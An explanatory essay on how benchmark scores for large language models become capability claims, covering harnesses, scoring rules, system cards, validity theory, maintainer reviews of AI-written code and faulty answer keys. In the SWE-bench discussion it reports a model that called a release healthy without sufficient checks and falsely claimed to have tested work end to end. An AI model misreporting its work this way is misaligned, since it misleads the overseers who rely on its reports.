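# How AI benchmark scores become claims about model capability, and the qualifications those claims need

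## What a benchmark score is and where companies publish it

In artificial intelligence, a benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Companies that develop large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, run each new model on dozens of benchmarks and publish the scores when they release it. Alongside the scores, they describe what the model can do, saying, for example, that it beats its rivals at software engineering or can work on its own for days. Such statements are capability claims because they go beyond the tasks the company scored. Customers use these claims to choose products, and companies rely on test results when deciding whether a model is safe to release.

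Whether a score supports a claim depends on how the company obtained the score, including the choice of tasks, the software around the model, the number of attempts and the marking method. A qualification is a stated fact of this kind whose omission could mislead a reader.

### From a task to a percentage

For example, several AI companies report scores on SWE-bench Pro, a test of programming. Deng, Da and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-Bench Pro*, took its items (individual tasks) from the histories of real software projects. They looked for consecutive saved versions between which a programmer had fixed a bug or added a feature. The model starts from the older version. The programmer's change is the reference solution, and the tests that came with it are used to mark the model's work.

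One item comes from Open Library, an Internet Archive project that aims to create a web page for every published book. The task is to add a feature that makes the site try Google Books when Amazon has no data on a book. The model receives a request for this feature, which a person has rewritten for clarity, and a list of requirements, such as logging a warning and skipping the book if Google Books returns more than one match. It also receives any specific function names the tests use.

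A language model only produces text, so it needs software called a harness to open files and run programs. The harness sends the model the task, carries out the commands the model writes, returns the output, and stops the attempt at a set limit. Deng and colleagues used a harness called SWE-Agent with a maximum of 50 turns. Engineers sometimes use separate terms for two parts of this software. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* uses "agent harness" for the part that lets the model act and "evaluation harness" for the part that assigns tasks and collects scores. The limits can affect the score. OpenAI's GPT-5 solved 41.8% of the public items in the main experiment of Deng and colleagues and 25.9% in runs with a $2 cost cap. The tester also chooses a reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much computation the model uses before it answers.

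Then a grader marks the result. SWE-bench Pro uses two groups of tests, and a result gets credit only if it passes all of them. The first group failed on the old version and must now pass, which is evidence that the change works. The second group passed before and must still pass, which is evidence that nothing else broke.

Other benchmarks use different grading methods. GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice science questions, needs only an answer key. For the proofs in the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad, Anthropic had three AI models mark each solution and kept the lowest mark. Anthropic's engineers point out that tests are fast and repeatable but can reject a valid answer in an unexpected form, while AI graders can handle open-ended work but may not give the same answer the same mark twice. Human experts remain the standard for checking both tests and AI graders, but they are slow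 and expensive.

The score is the average of the marks, but there is more than one way to average. Suppose a benchmark has three arithmetic problems and a model tries each five times. It gets the first right every time, the second three times and the third once. Its four wrong answers to the third problem are all the same number.

- Pass@1 counts every attempt and discards none. Nine of the 15 answers are right, so the score is 60%.
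- Pass@k counts an item as solved if at least one of k attempts succeeds. Every problem has at least one right answer, so pass@5 is 100%.
- Majority voting submits the most frequent answer to each problem. It gets the first two right and the third wrong, for a score of 67%.

The same 15 answers have produced three scores. A stricter measure, pass^k, requires all k attempts to succeed, and here it gives 33%. Anthropic recommends it for products that customers expect to work every time. An agent with a 75% chance of success per attempt succeeds three times in a row only about 42% of the time.

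Model comparisons usually use pass@1, often averaged over several complete runs to reduce the effect of luck. Google's *Model Evaluation* (2026), a methodology page for Gemini 3.5 Flash, reports all Gemini scores as pass@1 unless noted, and its "single attempt" scores do not use majority voting.

### The documents

Companies usually release a model with several documents for different readers. The announcement is for customers and the press. In the announcement for Claude Fable 5, launched on June 9, 2026, Anthropic called the model "state-of-the-art on nearly all tested benchmarks" and published a table of scores alongside reports from early users. One of them, the payments company Stripe, reported that the model had converted a 50-million-line codebase in a day, which would have taken a team more than two months by hand. Anthropic refers readers to its system card for details of the tests.

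A system card is a long technical document that reports a model's capability and safety tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and its sibling Claude Mythos 5 runs to more than 300 pages, and its likely readers are outside researchers, rival developers, officials and specialist journalists. Some companies split this material between documents. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026) is a short model card that tells developers what inputs the model accepts, where they can get it and what its known limits are. A separate methodology page explains how Google ran the tests. Anthropic also publishes risk reports, which assess the dangers of its models and are read mainly by safety researchers and regulators. The system card for each new model explains how the new results change that assessment.

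The model card is the oldest of these forms with a known starting point. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018), presented at a conference in January 2019, proposed a record of one to two pages for every released model, with a section for "Caveats and Recommendations". Its examples were a smile detector and a filter for toxic comments. Meta's *System Cards, a new resource for understanding how AI systems work* (2022) introduced what the company called its inaugural system card, which covered the ranking of posts on Instagram. Meta reasoned that a product combines many models, so a card for one of them does not describe the whole. OpenAI adopted the name for its image generators, and its *DALL·E 3 System Card* credits both earlier ideas in a footnote.

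### One number, taken apart

The two-page summary table in the June 2026 system card gives Claude Fable 5 a score of 80 on SWE-bench Pro. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, but Fable 5, the version for the general public, has extra safeguards. Separate AI classifiers look for requests about subjects such as cybersecurity and biology, and flagged requests can go to an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. This rerouting is called the fallback.

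Anthropic describes how it obtained the score of 80 in the table's caption, a short section on the SWE-bench family, and a general note in the introduction. It reports that it tested the final version of the model, with its public safeguards and the fallback switched on, and averaged five trials. The "standard configuration" was adaptive thinking (the model adjusts how long it reasons) at maximum effort, with default settings for the randomness of its output and a context window (the text the model can take in at once) of at most one million tokens, or word fragments. The trials included the model's "thinking blocks" in the "sampling results", a phrase the entry does not explain. Anthropic also refers readers to an earlier check for memorized answers.

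Even the effort level takes a small inference. The caption assigns the standard configuration to "all Mythos 5 results", and only the later section extends it to every SWE-bench variant, so Fable 5 very probably ran at maximum effort too. For the rest a reader has to guess:

| Missing from the entry | Nearest clue |
|---|---|
| The harness, with its prompt, tools and limits on turns and time | Anthropic names mini-SWE-agent for Terminal-Bench 2.1, another coding benchmark in the same card |
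| Which problems, and how many | Anthropic's card for an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, gives 731 for SWE-bench Pro, the size of the public set |
| Whether the model saw the lists of requirements and function names | Deng and colleagues include them by default |
| How many attempts fell back to Opus 4.8 | 20.9% of trials on Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
| Whether the model could find the solution in the project's version history | None |
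| The total number of tokens allowed per attempt | Only the ceiling on the context window |
| Signs of memorized answers in Fable 5 itself | The check covers Mythos Preview |
| The spread of the five trials | None |

The score is almost certainly for the public set of 731 problems, since Deng and colleagues keep the other two sets private. One contains 276 problems from startups' codebases, and the other contains 858 problems held in reserve to detect models that have become too well adapted to the public ones. If the score is for the public set, 80% means the model solved about 585 problems in an average trial.

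The fallback probably has little effect on this number as well. Mythos 5, which runs without the rerouting, scored 80.3%, a difference of about two problems. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, where a fifth of the trials fell back, the two versions differed by 3.7 points. The effect can be drastic elsewhere. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* describes an outside test of science questions on which the model's score fell from 93% to 56% once the testers counted refusals as failures.

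Omitting the harness is the more serious gap, because nobody outside the company can repeat the test without it. Other developers name theirs. Google specifies an internal version of its Antigravity harness and five runs for the same benchmark. *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026), the technical report on a model for scientific work, names Mini-SWE-Agent and mentions a repair to the official test environment, which could otherwise have let a model read the answers in the project's logs. Some companies also report margins of error. Mercor's *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* (2026) gives the same model 45.0% ± 4.1% on a test of office work by AI agents.

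The score of 80 comes with about half of its settings, though none of this suggests that it is wrong. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro are broken, but readers did not have this important estimate when the score came out.

### Three sentences that people run together

"It scored 80%" describes a past result for one version of a model, in one harness, on a particular list of problems. Anyone with the records could verify it.

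"It can fix most bugs" is a prediction about problems that nobody has tested. It would follow from the score only if the test items resembled the bugs that programmers meet, and in several respects they do not. Many are not bugs at all, as the Open Library request shows. Deng and colleagues also left out every change of ten lines or fewer, so everyday repairs could well be easier for the model than the test. But the detailed instructions make the test easier. Without the requirements and function names, GPT-5's score dropped from 25.9% to 8.4%, in part because the tests then rejected sound solutions that used other names.

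A claim that a model solves "most" tasks may not hold for a different selection of tasks. *Claude Fable 5 takes top spot on Senior SWE-Bench* (Ehrenberg, 2026) reported a month after the launch that Fable 5 solved 46.5% of the benchmark's tasks, and 29.1% when a judge also had to approve the solution's design. Fable 5 still ranked first on the stricter measure.

SWE-bench Pro doesn't test most of what the claim "It can do an engineer's job" covers. An engineer finds out what a vague request means, decides what is worth building and remains responsible for it after release. In SWE-bench Pro, someone else has already written the requirements, and the task is finished when the tests pass. Stripe's report is evidence that the model can take over large pieces of engineering work, but it concerns one project that a customer chose to describe. Results were much weaker on longer assignments. In *SWE-Marathon*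 (2026), a set of 20 tasks on which attempts averaged 27 million tokens, the leading coding agents of June 2026 solved fewer than 30%.

Anthropic did not make the third claim about its own research either. In the same system card as the score of 80, it judged the model "well below the capability level of our human engineers" at automating AI research and development. Its examples include a software release that the model reported as healthy without sufficient checks, and a piece of work that the model falsely claimed to have tested from end to end.

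## The steps from a score to a capability claim

Getting from "it scored 80% on SWE-bench Pro" to "it can do an engineer's job" takes several inferences, and any one of them can fail while the others hold. People who design examinations for humans have worked on this problem for decades, and much recent writing on AI benchmarks borrows a method from *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores* (Kane, 2013). Kane recommends writing out a claim as an argument that includes every inference and assumption between the answers and the conclusion, then judging whether the argument is complete and its parts are plausible. On this view, validity is a property of a particular interpretation of the scores rather than of the test itself, and a more ambitious interpretation needs more evidence.

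Kane's four inferences are scoring, generalization, extrapolation and decision. Claims about AI models usually need more steps, because they go from a score to an ability such as "reasoning", and then from that ability to performance on real work.

| Step | Assumption | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| From marked answers to a score | The marks are right and the average is a fair summary | Tests that reject sound solutions or accept bad ones |
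| From the score to performance on similar items | The items are a fair sample of what the same procedure would produce | Too few items, or answers the model has memorized |
| From similar items to an ability | Success on the items requires the ability | A shortcut that works on these items |
| From the ability to other tasks | The ability carries over when conditions change | A sharp drop when, say, the instructions become vague |
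| From other tasks to work in the world | The graded outcome is the one people need | Experts who reject work that passed |

Each step needs its own kind of evidence. *Validation of educational assessments*, a primer on Kane's method, lists a sampling strategy and a sufficient sample as evidence for generalization, and an authentic setting as evidence for extrapolation. Adding a thousand test items would therefore strengthen a claim about performance on similar items but not one about performance in the workplace. The table covers only inferences from success. Inferring inability from a low score needs a different argument, since a model can fail for other reasons.

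### What counts as similar, and what as the same ability

Kane calls the tasks a score directly represents the "universe of generalisation". *Reflections on a framework for validation five years on* (2015), an article from the examinations body Cambridge Assessment, explains it as the range of tasks that the assessment might reasonably have included, given its syllabus. For SWE-bench Pro, which has no syllabus, the rules Deng and colleagues used to choose and prepare the problems define this range. If the public problems are a fair sample of what those rules would produce, the score of 80 supports a prediction about performance on other problems of that kind.

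Moving from benchmark performance to a claim about an ability requires what Kalaitzidis (2026), in *The Evaluation Trap*, calls the transferability assumption, which is that performance on the benchmark supports an inference about the broader capability. He lists several ways this assumption can fail. One is "proxy substitution", in which a system passes by exploiting statistical regularities in the test tasks and its score is indistinguishable from that of a system with the real ability. Kalaitzidis therefore proposes asking of any benchmark whether a system without the relevant mechanism could pass it. That standard is stricter than many buyers need. Someone who wants bugs fixed need not care about the mechanism if the regularities the model exploits also occur in their own code. The mechanism matters when a claim extends to tasks where those regularities may be missing. A review of 445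 language-model benchmarks documented weaknesses in the step from benchmark performance to capability.

The philosopher Nelson Goodman described the underlying difficulty in 1955. He called a thing "grue" if it is green and first examined before a certain future date, or if it is blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far is green, so every one is also grue. The two descriptions fit the observations equally well, but they imply different colors for emeralds first examined after that date.

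*When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) applies the puzzle to AI tests. Suppose a model does well on legal questions that come with the relevant texts attached. Its answers fit "general legal reasoning" and "answering legal questions about supplied texts" equally well. The two descriptions imply different results when a lawyer asks for a memo and the model has to find the current law itself. More questions with texts attached can't settle which description is right. An evaluator has to change the condition that might matter, here the supplied texts, and see whether performance changes, as Deng and colleagues did when they withheld the lists of requirements in SWE-bench Pro.

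### The theory inside a percentage

Jo and Wilson (2026) argue in *Position*, a paper for a machine learning conference, that even the percentage itself is not a plain measurement. Anyone who treats a score as evidence of capability has already assumed some theory of what capability is, usually without stating it.

For most benchmarks the unstated theory is classical test theory, which dates from the early twentieth century. It splits an observed score φ into a true score θ and an error ε:

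φ = θ + ε

The error must average zero and must not depend on the true score. A student may misread a question on one test and make a lucky guess on another, but the average over many equivalent tests approaches the true score, θ. A benchmark score applies the same idea to each question and then takes the mean, so every question counts equally. The model's capability is by definition its average performance on questions of this kind.

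Item response theory, which underlies many adaptive school tests, starts from a hidden ability instead and asks how likely a test-taker with that ability is to get each item right:

probability correct = σ(aθ − b)

Here θ is the ability and b is the item's difficulty. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a probability. The item's discrimination, a, determines how steeply the chance of success rises with ability.

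Take four items with a difficulty of 0 and discriminations of 2, 2, 0.5 and 0.5. Model A solves only the two items with discrimination 2, and model B solves only the two with discrimination 0.5. Both score 50%, so in classical test theory they are equally capable. The formula gives these chances of success for a weak and a strong test-taker:

| Item's discrimination | Weak (θ = −1) | Strong (θ = 1) | Ratio |
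|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12% | 88% | 7.4 |
| 0.5 | 38% | 62% | 1.6 |

Solving an item with discrimination 2 is strong evidence of ability because weak test-takers rarely manage it, while solving one with discrimination 0.5 is weak evidence. Multiplying the ratios for all four answers, including the failures, shows that A's results are about 20 times more likely to come from the strong test-taker than from the weak one. For B, the odds are 20 to 1 in favor of the weak test-taker.

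The estimate is the value of θ that makes the observed answers most probable. For this formula, the predicted chances of success at that value, each multiplied by its item's discrimination, add up to the total discrimination of the items solved. This gives 4σ(2θ) + σ(0.5θ) = 4 for model A, so θ ≈ 0.86, while for model B the same expression equals 1, so θ ≈ −0.86.

Whether A is the better model depends on why some items have low discriminations, which evaluators estimate from other test-takers' answers. An item's grader may be faulty, so that strong models fail the item nearly as often as weak ones, and then the low weight is appropriate. But the item may instead test a skill that has little to do with the rest of the benchmark, in which case B has an ability that the formula barely counts.

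Jo and Wilson applied several theories to the same answers, from seven openly available language models on eight small tasks. The two theories above mostly ranked the models alike, which is reassuring for anyone who only needs a ranking. Their estimates of ability differed more. One model was equally accurate on two tasks but received a lower ability estimate on the task with the easier questions.

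The differences grew when the researchers estimated separate skills. In one version of the analysis, weak social reasoning was the only possible explanation for bad film recommendations. In another, they added a skill called "world knowledge" that could also explain the bad recommendations, and the estimates of social reasoning rose markedly although no answer had changed. A company's "social reasoning" score therefore depends partly on earlier assumptions about which skills each task requires.

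### Errors that do not average out

Both theories treat error as random noise, and Jo and Wilson think this is tolerable for people and wrong for language models. A model's success can shift with the wording of a question, the order of the answer options, the sampling temperature (which controls the randomness of its output) or the text that precedes the question. These shifts have a direction. The authors therefore extend the classical formula for item i:

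φᵢ = θᵢ + s(xᵢ) + r(h) + g(c) + … + εᵢ

The term s(xᵢ) is the shift from the item's phrasing, r(h) is the shift from settings such as temperature, and g(c) is the shift from context such as the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before the user's request). Only εᵢ is random noise in the traditional sense.

Suppose a benchmark's usual phrasing lowers a model's chance of success by five percentage points on every question. With 100 questions, the score will be about five points too low, plus or minus some random variation. With 10,000 questions, the random variation nearly disappears, but the score will still be about five points too low. A margin of error that reflects only the number of questions would therefore shrink around the wrong value.

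The classical theory could still apply if the shifts cancel out over all the natural ways to phrase a question. But benchmarks normally include only one phrasing per question, and the same few people or the same software write all of them, so the phrasings share a style and their shifts may not cancel. Testing several phrasings of each question helps but doesn't fully solve the problem, since nobody knows how often real users would choose each one.

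In everyday development, an engineer can still compare Monday's version of a model with Tuesday's if the same prompt lowers both scores by five points. Jo and Wilson accept that benchmarks can serve as rough tools for such comparisons, but they object when people reuse the scores outside their original context without revisiting the assumptions. A release announcement reuses scores in this way. Jo and Wilson propose an "Evaluation Card" on which evaluators would record what a higher score is supposed to mean and which sources of variation they held fixed.

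### What gives "reasoning" its meaning

Companies and researchers often name abilities that nobody can observe directly, such as reasoning. Psychologists call such abilities constructs, and they have disagreed since the 1950s about what it takes to measure one.

Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl proposed in 1955 that a construct gets its meaning from a "nomological network" of expected relations with other constructs and with observable results. In their view, a test of reasoning is sound if its scores relate to scores for other constructs, such as memory and knowledge, as the network predicts. Samuel Messick, and later Kane, asked instead whether the evidence supports the inferences that people draw from scores. Denny Borsboom and colleagues rejected both approaches in 2004 and proposed a stricter rule, that a test measures an attribute only if the attribute exists and differences in it cause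 the differences in scores.

*Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (Freiesleben, 2026) defends Cronbach and Meehl's approach for language models. Freiesleben considers the causal rule too demanding. To satisfy it, researchers would have to identify reasoning inside the model as a cause of its answers, and studies of models' internal workings have mainly isolated narrow things, such as a representation of the Golden Gate Bridge or a method of addition. He objects that Messick and Kane leave open what the test measures. Kane concedes that inferences about theoretical constructs typically need a nomological network as their foundation.

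Freiesleben wants researchers to draw the network before they write any test questions. For reasoning, he starts from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human abilities, in which reasoning covers narrow tasks such as continuing a number sequence or judging a syllogism. Researchers would build a benchmark for each task and check that independently made benchmarks for the same task agree. They would then combine the task scores into a reasoning score and compare many models. Across those models, the reasoning score should rise and fall with working memory and be unrelated to emotional intelligence. If this pattern doesn't appear, either the benchmarks or the network must be wrong. No rule decides which, but Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmarks first.

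He uses a theory of human minds because readers will do so anyway. People who read that a model is good at reasoning expect it to have the related abilities that a person who reasons well would have. A company that uses the word should therefore give readers some evidence that this expectation holds.

Reynolds replies that he doesn't use Kane's method in the way this objection assumes. He doesn't define reasoning or infer it from scores. He uses the method to ask whether a result on one set of cases extends to another, which researchers can test regardless of whether a claim about reasoning is correct or is made at all. He adds that even a perfect network of relations wouldn't show that those relations still hold once a company connects the model to a search system and has lawyers review its output.

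Reynolds cites Jung and colleagues (2026), who gave language models questionnaires designed for people and found roughly the correlations that psychological theory predicts, for example 0.47 between sexism and racism. But the models ranked differently on the questionnaires than on behavior in matching practical tasks, and for sexism and racism the two rankings ran in opposite directions. So scores can fit a network of predicted correlations and still be misleading about behavior. Freiesleben's procedure addresses this by also requiring a check against outside results whenever a score stands in for a real-world ability. But the capability claim then depends largely on that check, which is the kind of evidence Reynolds asks for.

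The relations among abilities may also change over time. Krakauer (2026) analyzed four benchmarks and found that a single common factor accounted for 92% of the variation among models from 2023 and 2024, but only 64% once models that reason at length before answering had arrived. Four benchmarks are too few to establish a new structure, and Krakauer calls the result preliminary, but it gives reason to doubt that a network fitted to one generation of models will suit the next. A company writing a release document is therefore safer naming the tasks on which the model improved. If it writes "reasoning" instead, Freiesleben's list reasonably describes the evidence it would need.

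### Why two sound studies may not make a chain

Kane quotes the familiar principle that a chain of reasoning is only as strong as its weakest link. Reynolds points out that this presupposes a chain. Evidence about AI usually comes from separate studies by different organizations, and somebody joins them up later. His non-composition principle is that good support for two inferences, each on its own, does not guarantee support for the two in sequence:

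Warr(C₁) ∧ Warr(C₂) ⇏ Warr(C₂ ∘ C₁)

"Warr" means that the evidence is sufficient for the intended use, and C₂ ∘ C₁ means drawing inference C₁ and then drawing C₂ from its result. For the two to connect, the result of C₁ has to match the starting point of C₂ in system, population of cases, conditions, outcome and period. If any of these differs, connecting the inferences requires further evidence that accounts for the difference.

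In an invented example from Reynolds, a model answers 90% of legal questions correctly when given the relevant texts, and lawyers in another study catch 99% of the fabricated citations in a research product's draft memos. Both percentages are true, but the product's search step misses a controlling case on 20% of requests, so a fifth of the reviewed memos are still defective. The benchmark didn't test searching, and the lawyers were looking for fabricated citations rather than missing ones.

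Checking the five respects would expose that gap, but a chain can fail even when all five match. Suppose two products each draft 100 memos, and the one with the higher benchmark score makes 10 defective drafts while the other makes 40. Reviewers catch 45 of the 50 defects, or 90%. Applying that rate to both products predicts that 1 defect will remain from the higher-scoring product and 4 from the other. But if the higher-scoring product's defects are mostly omissions, which are hard to spot, and the other's are mostly invented citations, which are easy to spot, the reviewers might catch 6 of the 10 and 39 of the 40. Then 4 defects would remain from the higher-scoring product and 1 from the other, the reverse of the prediction.

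In Reynolds's notation, B is the benchmark result, D the state of the draft and Z the state of the memo after review. The correct prediction is

P(Z | B) = Σ P(Z | D, B) × P(D | B)

where the sum runs over the possible states of the draft. The review study supplies only P(Z | D), the success of review averaged over all products. This can stand in for P(Z | D, B) if the benchmark result adds no information about review once the state of the draft is known, and in the example it does add some.

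LexisNexis, which sells legal research software, advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", and its competitor Casetext said that its assistant did not make up facts. Both companies based their claims on how their products worked. The products use retrieval-augmented generation, in which the software searches a legal database and gives the model the documents it finds before the model answers. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024) found that the companies provided no empirical evidence with these claims.

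"Hallucination-Free? Assessing the Reliability of Leading AI Legal Research Tools" tested one product from LexisNexis and two from Thomson Reuters on 202 legal queries. The researchers wrote or collected the queries, registered them before the test so that they could not pick convenient ones afterwards, and checked the answers by hand. An answer counted as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support what it said. All three products hallucinated on more than 17% of the queries, and the worst did on about 33%. LexisNexis's tool answered 65% accurately. One of the Thomson Reuters tools gave incomplete answers to more than 60%, meaning that it refused, missed the question or cited no authority for its key statements.

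The sellers were right that retrieval helps, since all three products hallucinated less than GPT-4 did without it. LexisNexis's promise was nearly true in a narrow sense, because the links led to real documents. But a lawyer who reads "hallucination-free" will expect more than a working link. When Magesh and colleagues asked the LexisNexis tool about notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional, it linked to a real case.

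The measured rates have similar limits. LexisNexis released a new version after the tests ended in April 2024, so the rates don't describe the later version. The tests also included 22 queries with a false premise and 70 about recent changes or differences between jurisdictions, and this mixture may be harder than a typical day's work.

A law firm could avoid the long chain of inferences by testing the finished product on its own requests. In another invented example from Reynolds, an employment-law group checks 200 lawyer-reviewed memos on each of two kinds of question and will tolerate a defect rate of up to 3%. It finds one defective memo (0.5%) for the first kind and 18 (9%) for the second. The firm can approve the product for the first kind and refuse it for the second without knowing whether the model has any general ability in legal reasoning. The test replaces the inference from the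 benchmark but doesn't confirm it, because a single product has only one benchmark score to compare with its defects, which isn't enough to show whether higher scores go with fewer defects.

### From passing tests to merged code

Programming has unusually direct evidence about how performance on graded tasks relates to real-world work. In open-source projects, a programmer submits a change as a pull request, and the project's maintainers decide whether to merge it. Benchmarks such as SWE-bench use automatic tests instead. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has twice compared maintainers' decisions with test results.

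In METR's *Research Update* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from two large projects. Its work passed the original programmers' tests 38% of the time (±19 points). METR then reviewed 15 of the submissions, including four that had passed, and judged that none was ready to merge. All four passing submissions lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had faulty or missing documentation. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix a passing submission, about a third of the 1.3 hours the original programmers needed for a whole task. So the model had done useful work, but calling the tasks it passed "solved" would overstate what it did.

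Four passing submissions is a very small sample, and METR's own staff judged them. METR's *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) improved on both points. Four active maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 pull requests by five AI models, covering 95 problems in SWE-bench Verified, an older benchmark related to SWE-bench Pro. METR mixed in 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged years before, and didn't tell the maintainers which changes were written by AI.

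The maintainers accepted only 68% of those human changes. Some of their rejections therefore reflect strictness or chance, and METR corrected for this by dividing every acceptance rate by 68%. A model whose work they accepted 34% of the time gets an adjusted rate of 50%. The adjusted acceptance rate was still 24.2 percentage points below the test pass rate, with a standard error (the typical size of the chance error) of 2.7 points, compared with a gap of 34.9 points before the correction. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI submissions that pass the tests.

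The maintainers rejected some changes only because they were untidy or ignored the project's conventions. They rejected others because they broke other code or failed to fix the problem, which the tests should have caught. The comparison favored the models in one respect, because METR asked the maintainers to overlook missing tests, a fault it had found in every passing submission the year before.

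A model's time horizon, a popular way of describing its capability, depends heavily on how success is judged. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a person would need, at which the model succeeds half the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the newest model in the study, METR calculated a time horizon of about 50 minutes when success meant passing the tests and about 8 minutes when it meant getting the maintainers' approval. Both values are rough because most SWE-bench tasks fall within a narrow range of lengths, but the time horizon is clearly shorter by the maintainers' standard.

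These results refute the claim that a benchmark pass means finished work, at least for models up to the autumn of 2025. They don't show that the models were incapable of producing mergeable code. Each had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human programmers normally revise a change after review, and METR thinks that better prompting could remove many of the faults. In *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review*, Nachuma and Zibran (2026) studied pull requests that AI agents had submitted to real projects and found that the agents succeeded when they responded to reviewers and moved toward what the reviewers wanted. Part of the gap that METR measured is therefore due to the models working without a reviewer.

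It is less clear whether the gap is growing. The rate of acceptance by maintainers rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the pass rate, but the difference is smaller and no longer statistically significant if one counts only the models that led the field when released.

Evidence from ordinary work is more favorable to recent models. METR had found that AI tools from early 2025 slowed experienced open-source developers. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), newer tools appear to speed developers up meaningfully. The size of the effect is uncertain because some developers declined to take part or kept certain work out of the study. METR believes the true gain was probably larger than the gain measured in the raw data.

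Epoch AI, a research organization, examined 7,524 pull requests that OpenAI's public Codex project had accepted between April 2025 and June 2026. It asked three AI models to estimate how long an experienced engineer would have needed for each without AI. By these estimates, on a small but growing share of working days, one contributor's output would have taken such an engineer more than 24 hours. Every change had already been merged, so the disagreement between tests and maintainers doesn't arise. But people and AI tools produced the work together, the hours are estimates by AI models, and the project belongs to a company that builds such tools. The result supports a claim about what contributors to that project accomplish with AI, but doesn't show how much a model would accomplish there alone.

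## What the test questions and the grading can support

The maintainers in METR's study rejected some AI-written changes that passed every test but did not fix the problem. Lax tests are one of several benchmark design faults that limit what a score can support. Others include mistakes in the answer key and questions that models saw during training.

### Which ability the questions cover

The review of 445 benchmarks mentioned earlier is *Measuring what Matters* by Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025). They began with 46,114 papers from leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search narrowed these to 2,189 and a language model to 522, which 29 expert reviewers read, keeping 445. For each paper, one main reviewer answered a fixed list of questions about the ability the benchmark was meant to measure, its tasks, its scoring and its authors' claims. When two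 reviewers independently read the same 46 papers, they agreed only moderately (0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), so the review's percentages are approximate.

About 78% of the papers defined the ability they tested. The reviewers judged 48% of those definitions to be contested because the term has either many possible meanings or no clear one. That leaves roughly 41% of all benchmarks with a widely accepted definition. Only 16% of the papers used a margin of error or a statistical test to compare models.

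Many benchmarks reuse old questions, though Bean and colleagues give conflicting figures for how many. In their results, 42.6% of benchmarks took items from earlier benchmarks and 38.2% took them from human exams and other existing sources. In their recommendations, 38.2% is the share for earlier benchmarks and exams combined. The first version is more plausible, since a combined share can't be smaller than one of its parts. Reused questions are still shaped by the purpose they were written for. For example, the AIME, an American mathematics competition, bans calculators, so its questions use numbers that are easy to work with by hand. A high score on it is therefore poor evidence that a model can handle large numbers.

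The review covers conference papers up to 2024 and misses benchmarks that companies published on their own, which now make up much of a typical release table.

Even a well-defined benchmark may cover only part of its subject. In *BenchBrowser*, Diddee, Yauney and colleagues (2026) built a search tool for about 70,000 items from more than 20 benchmark suites. They found far more relevant items for programming in Python than for programming in Go, another common language. They also found that the ranking of models can depend on question format. Models that led on a multiple-choice quiz about Hinduism came nearly last on passage-completion items about the same religion.

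A claim about "programming" should name the languages and the kind of task. All 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, for years the most prominent coding benchmark, are in Python. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, notes in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* that the public part of SWE-bench Pro adds Go, TypeScript and JavaScript.

### Wrong keys and faulty graders

The answer key for MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, is wrong on about 6.7% of questions, according to *Lie to Me* (2026), a study of models' written reasoning. A model that always gave the correct answer would therefore score about 93%. To score higher, it would have to give some of the key's wrong answers.

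Errors in the answer key can reverse a comparison between two models. Suppose a test has 1,000 questions and the key is wrong for 40 of them. Model A answers 950 of the other 960 correctly. It also gives the true answer to all 40 questions with a wrong key but gets no credit for them, so it scores 95%. Model B answers 945 of the 960 correctly and gives the same wrong answer as the key on 25 of the 40, so it scores 97%. Model A is right on 99% of the questions and model B on at most 96%. Model B may share a popular misconception with the people who wrote the key, or it may have memorized the key.

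Leading models now often score within a few percentage points of each other. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of a model launched in September 2026, lists GPQA Diamond scores from 92.6% to 96.0% for six models. Each of the test's 198 questions is worth about half a point, so Astra's 1.4-point lead over OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, amounts to about three questions. Experts checked this test more carefully than MMLU, but three wrong answers in the key would be enough to account for the lead, even before allowing for chance.

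*Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) measured how many of the remaining model errors came from faults in the benchmarks. The researchers inspected by hand every model error on widely used tests, many with scores already close to the maximum. On 8 of the 14 tests for which they give a percentage, at least 75% of the apparent errors came from wrong answer keys or bad questions. Cleaning the tests let the researchers pick out the real mistakes, which the faulty items had obscured. Almost every model still made some on almost every test, although the questions were simple.

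Badly written questions can also lower a score. *BenchMarker* (2026) found that ten models were less accurate on multiple-choice items that broke two or more rules of good question writing. A company that reports a score near the top of a test should say how many items have been checked and how many were faulty.

Graders for AI agents can fail more badly, because they have to judge the result of a long series of actions. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) cites a study of ten popular agent benchmarks that found flawed tasks in seven. An agent that did nothing passed 38% of one set of airline-booking tasks. This can happen when the correct response to a request is to leave the records unchanged, for example because the customer isn't entitled to a refund. A score of 45% on such a test would look respectable to anyone who didn't know this, so the do-nothing agent's score should be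 reported alongside it. In another study Caban cites, agents' success rates varied by up to nine percentage points depending on which language model played the customer.

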